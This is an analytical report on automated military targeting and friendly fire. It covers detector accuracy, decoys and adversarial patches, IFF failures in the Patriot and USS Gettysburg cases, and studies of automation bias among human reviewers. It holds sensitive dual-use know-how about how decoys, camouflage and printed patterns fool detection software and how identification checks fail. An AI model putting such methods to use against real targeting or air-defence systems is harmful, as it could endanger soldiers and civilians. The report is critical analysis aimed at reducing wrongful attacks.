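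Detectors did worst on small objects seen from the air, which are mostly what a searching drone has to find. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detectors on non-public footage of people and vehicles recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. Under a lenient rule for how closely a detector's box had to match the object, the best detector scored 29 out of 100 overall. Under a stricter rule, none scored above 10 on small objects in the aerial footage. "Small" meant fewer than about 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size of a tank when each pixel covers 22 centimetres of ground.

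These scores make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. A detector sometimes lost marks for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters for locating the tank. More importantly, nobody had trained these detectors on military images. Extra training on civilian drone footage from China raised one detector's aerial score from 17.5 to 27.1. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data remains crucial.

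Armed forces have such data, and their own systems probably do better than these. How much better is unknown, because the Pentagon has not published recognition rates for Collaborative Combat Aircraft or the Replicator drones. The public studies are poor evidence of any fielded weapon's error rate, but they are useful evidence of how scores fall when conditions change, since that drop appeared with several sensors and kinds of software.

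### Damage, decoys and deliberate deception

Damage can cause targeting software to miss a working tank or select a wreck. The software may not recognise a tank that has lost a track and its side armour, although the crew can still fire the gun. A burnt-out tank may keep its shape and draw repeated attacks, which endanger anyone salvaging parts from it. An infrared camera can help tell the two apart, because a wreck has no warm engine, but the crew of a working tank can also switch off the engine and let it cool.

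Civilian software, such as that used in self-driving cars, mostly has to detect objects that nobody has tried to hide. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of thermal target detection, points out that concealment in defence is deliberate. Special coatings and heat management can also reduce a vehicle's contrast in infrared images, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026). An enemy who learns what the software looks for can therefore make it miss more targets.

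Decoys lower the software's specificity. Suppose the 980 other vehicles on the road include 20 inflatable tanks, and the software flags all 20. With the 48 ordinary false positives, there are now 68 false alerts and 19 real ones, and precision falls from 28 to 22 per cent. An attack on a decoy wastes a munition and may kill people if the decoy stands near a house.

A subtler deception uses patterns that mean nothing to a person but disrupt the software. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that printed patterns lowered a detector's scores for vehicles seen from above, both outdoors and on a computer. They tested an old detector and had full knowledge of how it worked, which an enemy usually lacks. A pattern that works against one program may also fail against another. But if thousands of drones carry the same software,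 one successful pattern would work against all of them, whereas human observers rarely share exactly the same weakness.

### Recognising an object is not judging its legal status

All the figures so far concern what an object is, not whether an armed force is allowed to attack it. The image often isn't enough to determine that.

Software that labels a military ambulance as a military vehicle is correct, but the law of armed conflict protects the ambulance while it does medical work. A civilian pickup can become a lawful target when soldiers use it to carry mortar shells, while another of the same model 50 metres behind it may be carrying a family away from the fighting.

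Judging whether a person is a lawful target is even harder. A fighter lying on the ground may be taking cover, or may be wounded and unable to fight, in which case an attack is unlawful. Raised arms may signal surrender. A civilian who joins the fighting and then stops can change status twice within an hour without looking any different. Judging that status requires knowing what the person has been doing and why. A classifier could usefully learn to recognise raised hands as a reason to stop an attack, but a person whose hands are down is not necessarily a lawful target.

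Research on detectors mostly leaves this question out. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", so software could score perfectly on their test without distinguishing a tank from a car. They left the threat assessment to a human operator.

In the worked example, 65 per cent of the approved targets were military vehicles. If a tenth of those were ambulances or otherwise protected, the share of lawful targets would drop to 58 per cent. If some of the false positives were civilian trucks carrying ammunition, the share would rise. A commander can't work out from recognition accuracy alone whether the share of lawful targets is above or below 65 per cent.

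Information from other sources can help, but it has its own errors. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* points out that these lists can be out of date, and that much of what is known about civilians is in aid workers' reports, videos and social media posts. AI could search this material faster than people can, which may be a better use of AI than recognising vehicles, but software can misread text too. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), a language model that classified conflict reports mistook battles between armed groups for violence against civilians in 11 per cent of cases in Nigeria and 18 per cent in Cameroon. It never made the opposite error. That is the safer direction for protecting civilians, but another model might not err the same way.

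### Could machines outperform people?

Some researchers, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued this since the 2000s, think machines could eventually make these decisions better than soldiers. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they may shoot early because waiting could get them killed. A drone carries no crew, so its designers can make it wait for a clearer view. Software can also examine every frame from several sensors for hours without the lapses in concentration that people have, and engineers can test the same version thousands of times.

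These are good reasons to expect an advantage in some tasks, but they don't show that it exists. They also apply better to recognising objects than to judging people's conduct. A machine doesn't tire, but if it was trained on the wrong data, it will keep making mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

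The Maven figures, 84 per cent for people and about 60 per cent for the software, appear to count only how often each recognised a tank, and omit how often each called something else a tank. An example with invented specificities shows why that matters. Suppose that, on the road with 1,000 vehicles, soldiers have a sensitivity of 84 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. They flag about 17 real targets and 49 others, so their precision is 26 per cent. If the software has a sensitivity of only 60 per cent but a specificity of 99 per cent, it flags 12 real targets and 10 others, and its precision is 55 per cent. The software would miss more tanks but endanger far fewer civilians. The real specificities could just as easily favour the soldiers.

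A fair comparison would give people and software the same images and background information, with real targets in a realistic share of the images. It would report missed targets and false positives separately for each. The images would have to come from places new to both the software and the soldiers, and include snow, camouflage, decoys and civilian vehicles. People would need a realistic amount of time, since a soldier with a minute to study an image will do better than one with three seconds.

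The comparison should also include people who use the software. A US Army colonel claimed success for this combination after a 2021 exercise called Scarlet Dragon, saying that AI had improved accuracy and sped up decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If people using software do better than either people or software alone, better recognition is a reason to give soldiers the software rather than replace them with it.

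A test of how well machines and people judge legal status would also need correct answers to score them against. Testers know which tanks they parked in a field, but to establish whether a man was surrendering they would need evidence about what he was doing and a panel of lawyers to judge it, and the lawyers might disagree. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that machines can outperform people is plausible for finding tanks in open country but has very little evidence behind it for deciding which people an armed force may lawfully attack.

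## How friendly fire happens

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces. Different countries can fly the same fighter jets, so armed forces must identify whose jet it is as well as what type it is. The United States and Kuwait both fly the F/A-18, for example, and Iran bought American fighters before its 1979 revolution. Armed forces therefore run separate checks for friendly aircraft before they fire, and friendly fire can happen when those checks fail.

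### How forces tell friend from foe

The main check is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an *interrogator* on a ship, ground battery or fighter sends a coded radio signal and a *transponder* on the aircraft being checked automatically replies with a code. IFF has several modes, which can work in parallel. In the 2003 Iraq war, all coalition aircraft used the unencrypted Mode 1, and Mode 4 provided an encrypted check. US forces have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, which has stronger encryption.

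IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft also gives no valid reply if its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. Identification can also fail if the interrogator lacks the right codes or its software attaches a reply to the wrong radar track.

Radar can sometimes identify an aircraft's type without a reply from the aircraft. The spinning blades of a jet engine change the radar echo in a pattern that depends on the engine, and software can compare this pattern with a library of known patterns. The method works poorly when the blades are hidden from the radar, and it can't distinguish friend from foe when both sides fly the same type.

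Friendly aircraft also report their positions over a data link. The main American one is Link 16, which connects ships and fighters. The receiving unit matches each report to a radar track and labels the track friendly. If the link fails, the reports stop or go out of date. A jet flying at 250 metres a second travels 15 kilometres in a minute, so the unit can match an old report to the wrong track.

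Planners can also reserve routes, altitudes and speeds for returning aircraft. This method does not require working electronics when defenders decide whether to fire, but it fails if a damaged aircraft leaves its route, the defenders never receive the plan, or an enemy missile flies along the route.

A fighter pilot, unlike a ground battery, can fly closer to an aircraft and look at it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said pilots usually interrogate the transponder first, then identify the aircraft by eye if no friendly reply comes back. Even then, he said, a missing reply doesn't justify an attack unless the aircraft shows hostile intent.

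### How much silence proves

Suppose 100 aircraft are flying near a missile battery, 95 of them friendly and five hostile. If 4 per cent of the friendly transponders fail, an average of 3.8 friendly aircraft don't reply (95 × 0.04), and neither do the five hostile ones. Only 57 per cent of the silent aircraft are therefore hostile (5 / 8.8). Even with 96 per cent of the friendly transponders working, a crew that fired at every silent aircraft would attack about four friendly aircraft for every five hostile ones.

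This is the formula for precision, with silence in place of an alert, so the answer again depends heavily on the mix of aircraft.

| Aircraft in the area | What fails | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friendly, 50 hostile | 4% of transponders | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| 95 friendly, 5 hostile | 4% of transponders | 3.8 | 5 | 57% |
| 99 friendly, 1 hostile | 4% of transponders | 4 | 1 | 20% |
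| 95 friendly, 5 hostile | The battery's interrogator | 95 | 5 | 5% |

When the interrogator is broken, the lack of a reply gives no information about whether an aircraft is hostile. The 5 per cent is the share of aircraft that were hostile to begin with.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails for reasons unrelated to the first. If position reports missed one friendly aircraft in ten, an average of only 0.38 friendly aircraft would fail both checks, and an aircraft that failed both would be hostile 93 per cent of the time. But one fault can make several checks fail. A power failure can disable both an aircraft's transponder and its data link, and a fault in a ship's combat system can corrupt the information about every aircraft around it.

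### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a US Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, and their missile killed both men aboard.

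The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, reports that the software worked as its programmers intended, but that they had given it very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. An Australian Army analysis in The Cove concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

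The crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The operators were also newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal.

The IFF check failed on both the Tornado and the battery. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The battery could have used Mode 1 as a second check, but it had not loaded the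 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The other safeguards did not help either. The battery lacked the wider air picture, which might have shown that an aircraft with a dead transponder was friendly. The Tornado was flying at the published height and speed for its return, but planners had written that procedure without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were.

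The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that software chose the targets. Automation did contribute, because software produced the false label, but people decided to fire and complied with their rules of engagement.

Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The system had displayed a ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None*. Interference between radars had probably created a false track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to ready its launchers, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles homed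 in on White's jet. On this account, automation was a much more direct cause than in the Tornado case, because the system fired before anyone had decided to attack.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined both shootdowns. It warned that the data were often too limited to determine exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses.

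The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. It also found that radars and command systems did not share or match their data nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The last weakness was that Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile.

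At that ratio, an object that sends no transponder reply is much more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile, even if transponders rarely fail. If one in a thousand failed, there would be 41 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so 18 per cent of silent objects would be missiles (9 / 50). With the 4 per cent failure rate used earlier, the figure would be about half a per cent. The crews also had other evidence, because a ballistic missile's speed and path normally distinguish it from a jet. But with thousands of friendly flights for every missile, even a classifier that rarely errs can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

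The Patriot's automation did well at its main job, stopping missiles. The board counted at least eight of the nine missile engagements as successes, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. SpaceNews left this out when it summarised the board's findings as too much autonomy for the Patriot, though its summary is accurate about how the system operated. If an air defence waits for a careful human check of every track, it may shoot down fewer friendly aircraft, but more of the people it protects may die.

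The physicist Theodore Postol proposed a simpler safeguard in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Since Iraq's air force was grounded, he said, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". The advice was sound, but it would not have prevented either shootdown on its own, because the Patriot displays had wrongly shown the planes as missiles. A rule about what to attack depends on identifying the target correctly.

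The board recommended more operator control, better IFF and safe return corridors. More control also requires different training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that found operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture had weakened.

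In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died.

### The Super Hornet shot down by USS Gettysburg

More than two decades later, newer equipment failed in similar ways. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before the missile struck, and both survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

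The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook the Navy jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF display sometimes showed old information, left out Mode 5 replies or failed to match them with other tracking data. Link 16 had also repeatedly dropped out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had faults.

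The crew could have caught the error in several ways, but they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the IFF fault, so the returning jets looked like unknown contacts. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

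The officer running the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an attack on a friendly jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). During that time, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, gives the causes as too little joint training, weak "backup" from the crew and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the equipment, which the full investigation covers. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the automated system that combines a warship's sensor data and controls its weapons.

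Both explanations are needed, because the faulty IFF made friendly jets look unknown and the crew treated that result as meaningful, thinking the system was working. A check that fails without anyone noticing can be more dangerous than no check, since a crew that knows its IFF is broken has a reason to try the radio before firing.

The ship's captain, not a machine, chose whom to attack, and investigators judged his decision neither "responsible nor prudent". The case shows that human approval can fail to prevent friendly fire. The captain had full authority over the weapon but approved two wrongful shots because his information was wrong and his team could not correct it.

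### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, described the shootdowns as a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

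The official accounts do not establish who fired or why. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. A video of uncertain authenticity seems to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 engaging an F-15E within visual range, according to The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) suggested that wrong IFF codes or a malfunction could explain the first misidentification, but not the decision to open fire.

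If those reports are right, a pilot in a cockpit made the mistake, and he was probably close enough to recognise the jets. No public evidence suggests that software selected the targets. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) compares the case with one from 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, and the pilots had misidentified the helicopters by eye.

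A more recent loss, of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, is still unexplained. The pilot survived. US officials were investigating friendly fire as one possibility but had not ruled out an Iranian hit or a mechanical failure, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The loss can't be counted as friendly fire unless investigators confirm that cause. An unnamed official said that near misses were common in the strait because fighters must fly close to drones and missiles to stop them, and "it's hard to tell what's what". Collaborative Combat Aircraft may have to operate in similar conditions.

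### How a Collaborative Combat Aircraft could check its target

When the Air Force announced the first CCA missile shot, it did not explain how the drone would check for friendly aircraft before firing at a real target. Both types of CCA have fired only at digital targets, so those launches did not test whether a CCA could tell a hostile jet from an allied one whose transponder had failed.

A CCA could carry its own interrogator and repeat the identity check just before firing, even after losing contact with the pilot. But the interrogator's radio signal may reveal the aircraft, and losing an encrypted interrogator over enemy territory would be a security risk. Alternatively, the pilot's fighter could run the check, or a radar plane could supply the target's identity over the data link. The CCA would then need less equipment but would depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

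Whichever aircraft runs the check, the cockpit display should show "no reply" separately from "hostile", so that the pilot can look for another kind of evidence. In the worked example with 95 friendly aircraft, a display that marked every silent aircraft as hostile would be wrong 43 per cent of the time.

If a CCA lost its link after approval and attacked anyway, nobody could correct a mistaken identification. The Tornado would probably have been classified differently if the Patriot crew had waited, so even a short delay can matter. Requiring a new IFF check immediately before weapon release would identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder had started working again, but not one whose transponder was still broken.

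The Patriot crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them. A CCA has no crew to protect, so it could wait, or fly closer and send back a camera image. It would lose this advantage if its orders allowed it to fire early to protect itself or the fighter behind it. Flying closer also takes time and may give away the CCA's position.

### Drones under fire from their own side

Friendly air defences may also fail to recognise a CCA. A small, fast jet descending towards a base without an IFF reply would look rather like a cruise missile. With nobody aboard to answer a radio call, the air-defence battery would need to know which ground station to contact.

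After the Tornado loss, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would suit a CCA, because software can repeat the check throughout a flight and report a failure to the controller, as long as the data link works.

Small drones are harder to protect with identification transponders, which add weight, cost and power demand and contain secret codes that the enemy could recover from a crashed drone. Units can instead tell one another when and where their drones will fly, but this information may not reach every soldier with a jammer or a shotgun. In Ukraine, both armies fly similar commercial models, so it is hard to tell from a drone's shape which side owns it.

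Jamming adds to the losses, since Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. A drone can be lost to its own side this way without anyone aiming at it, and its unit may be unable to tell whose jammer was responsible.

Counts of lost drones are poor evidence of how often friendly fire happens. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers in operations against Iran by August 2026, but its list doesn't break those losses down by cause. No reliable public figure has surfaced for the share of drones that any force loses to its own defences and jammers. This is a guess, but the share could be large among small drones near the front, where friendly jamming is common.

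Defenders will soon have more weapons against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of these weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons.

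Anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, officials must also record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Delay carries a risk, as the deaths at the Kuwaiti port showed. But a jammer that is safe at a base with no drones of its own may disrupt operations or cause more serious harm at one that launches hundreds. Whether reviewers treat the presence of friendly drones as a material change will matter more than whether they take ten days or a hundred. Recording every friendly drone that a counter-drone weapon hits or jams would also help commanders weigh the risk of not using these weapons against a measured risk of using them.

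### No public rate for autonomous drones

No public friendly-fire rate is known for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have not yet been used in combat, or for the Replicator drones, the Russian V2U or any other autonomous drone.

The nearest figure for a highly automated weapon is the Patriot's friendly-fire rate. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 war and called the rate unacceptable. That matches two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, if the other nine were against ballistic missiles. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 sorties, the same two losses are one for every 20,500 flights.

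A Patriot crew deciding whether to fire needs the friendly-fire rate per engagement, while a pilot flying past the battery cares more about the rate per flight. An air force could accurately report a very low rate per flight for a CCA that rarely fires but is often wrong when it does. Any published rate for CCAs should therefore come with the numbers of shots, friendly aircraft within range and near misses. Eleven engagements are also far too few to predict the rate in the next war, especially for a different weapon with different software.

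## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

The captain of USS Gettysburg had full authority over his missiles and still approved two shots at friendly jets. A person's approval makes attacks more accurate only if that person rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Researchers have measured how well people do this in experiments, mostly with civilians.

### What an approval adds

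Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as an incorrect label marking a bus as a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry described a narrower conflict, in which the system's data showed the airliner climbing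 while crew members reported that it was descending.

The earlier example of the road with 68 alerts, 19 for military vehicles and 49 false positives, shows how each tendency affects an attack. The table gives the average result for four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Real targets approved | False positives approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 9.5 | 24.5 | 28% |
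| Rejects 80% of false positives and 5% of real targets | 18.1 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Rejects 95% of false positives and 40% of real targets | 11.4 | 2.5 | 82% |

A reviewer who rejects half of all alerts at random spares half of the civilian vehicles flagged as targets, but a commander could achieve the same by attacking half as often. Rejecting more alerts doesn't by itself make the approved targets more likely to be military. To judge human review, we therefore need to know how often reviewers reject wrong alerts and how often they reject correct ones.

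### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a partly hidden aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After each answer, most received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

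Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge overrating how much they understand.

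But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is better evidence of who is easily swayed than of how many errors a competent reviewer would miss.

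In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol marked each image as an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children, and the robot had described itself as fallible.

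In the laboratory version, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In an online version with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's humanlike appearance and speech made little difference, since a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box still changed 65.1 per cent of answers.

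The robot's agreement also made participants who kept their answer about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was random and so gave no evidence that they were right.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task was not a model of real military targeting. The image in front of the participants didn't contain the answer, so they could check the robot's judgment only against a faint memory. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well an analyst studying clear video would catch errors. It is more relevant to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) pilot who sees a symbol marked "hostile" and has no other information about the aircraft.

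Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, had encountered the problem about two decades earlier, when she helped design the controls for the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile. Tests of a rough prototype that helped operators redirect missiles pointed to a risk of automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance.

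### Experiments with soldiers and other professionals

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

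This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The estimates adjust for both, but not for all the other differences between West Point cadets and civilians. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

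The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, but this figure probably includes rounds in which people had no reason to change their answer because it already matched the advice. Otherwise, since the advice was right in roughly half of the rounds, people would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer.

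The largest military experiment suggests that personnel tend to distrust the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) on what appears to be the same research reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, but that the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

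Participants were therefore most sceptical where a mistake would kill the most people, which counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But a difference in how they treated two sources of advice doesn't show that they caught errors from either one. Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of human recommendations and 60 per cent of the machine's. They are more wary of the machine, but could still be approving its right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, like the random reviewer in the table. The researchers caution that this is a single study with clear limitations.

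Other military studies also found little blind trust. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of moral advice in military decisions, participants often distrusted a robot adviser, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice or admit that a machine influenced them, so their own accounts are weaker evidence than their choices.

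Expertise doesn't remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Unlike Holbrook's participants, all the radiologists had the evidence in front of them and were professionally trained to read it.

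### How far the results carry over

There appear to be no published experiments with serving drone crews or CCA pilots. Nobody could die in the existing studies, and it is hard to say which way this affects the results. Real stakes may make people check more carefully, but fear and haste may make them check less.

The high rate of wrong advice in these experiments probably matters more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 300 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. A fielded system that is usually right may therefore be harder to supervise than the random advisers they used.

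Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, so 40 get through. A better aid makes only ten errors in 1,000, but its reviewer has stopped looking closely and catches 20 per cent, so eight get through. The better aid is still safer, but almost all of that safety comes from the software, because the reviewer catches only two errors. An armed force that described human approval as its main safeguard would be badly mistaken about what prevents wrongful attacks.

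The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission, so they can't show how often a supervisor would miss a civilian the software had failed to detect. This is a serious gap for any weapon that a person only watches and can stop.

### Why the machine's own picture is a weak check

A display marks real targets and false positives with the same symbol. If a reviewer sees nothing else, precision on the example road stays at 28 per cent, whatever share of the alerts they approve.

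Seeing the image that the software used helps, but the image may mislead the supervisor too. A good check needs information that the same fault would not have corrupted, such as an up-to-date record of friendly positions or a report from someone near the target.

The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Labels made no significant difference to people who could see a simple scene, and cadets who could compare an aircraft with a guide rarely followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants had nothing to check the advice against and deferred to the machine most of the time. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed in many other ways, and the radiologists didn't always use the good evidence they had.

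Reviewers also can't assess what the system doesn't show them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, from cases in which the software has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. If a system lists three vehicles to attack but omits the clinic beside one of them, the commander won't learn about the clinic by studying the list carefully.

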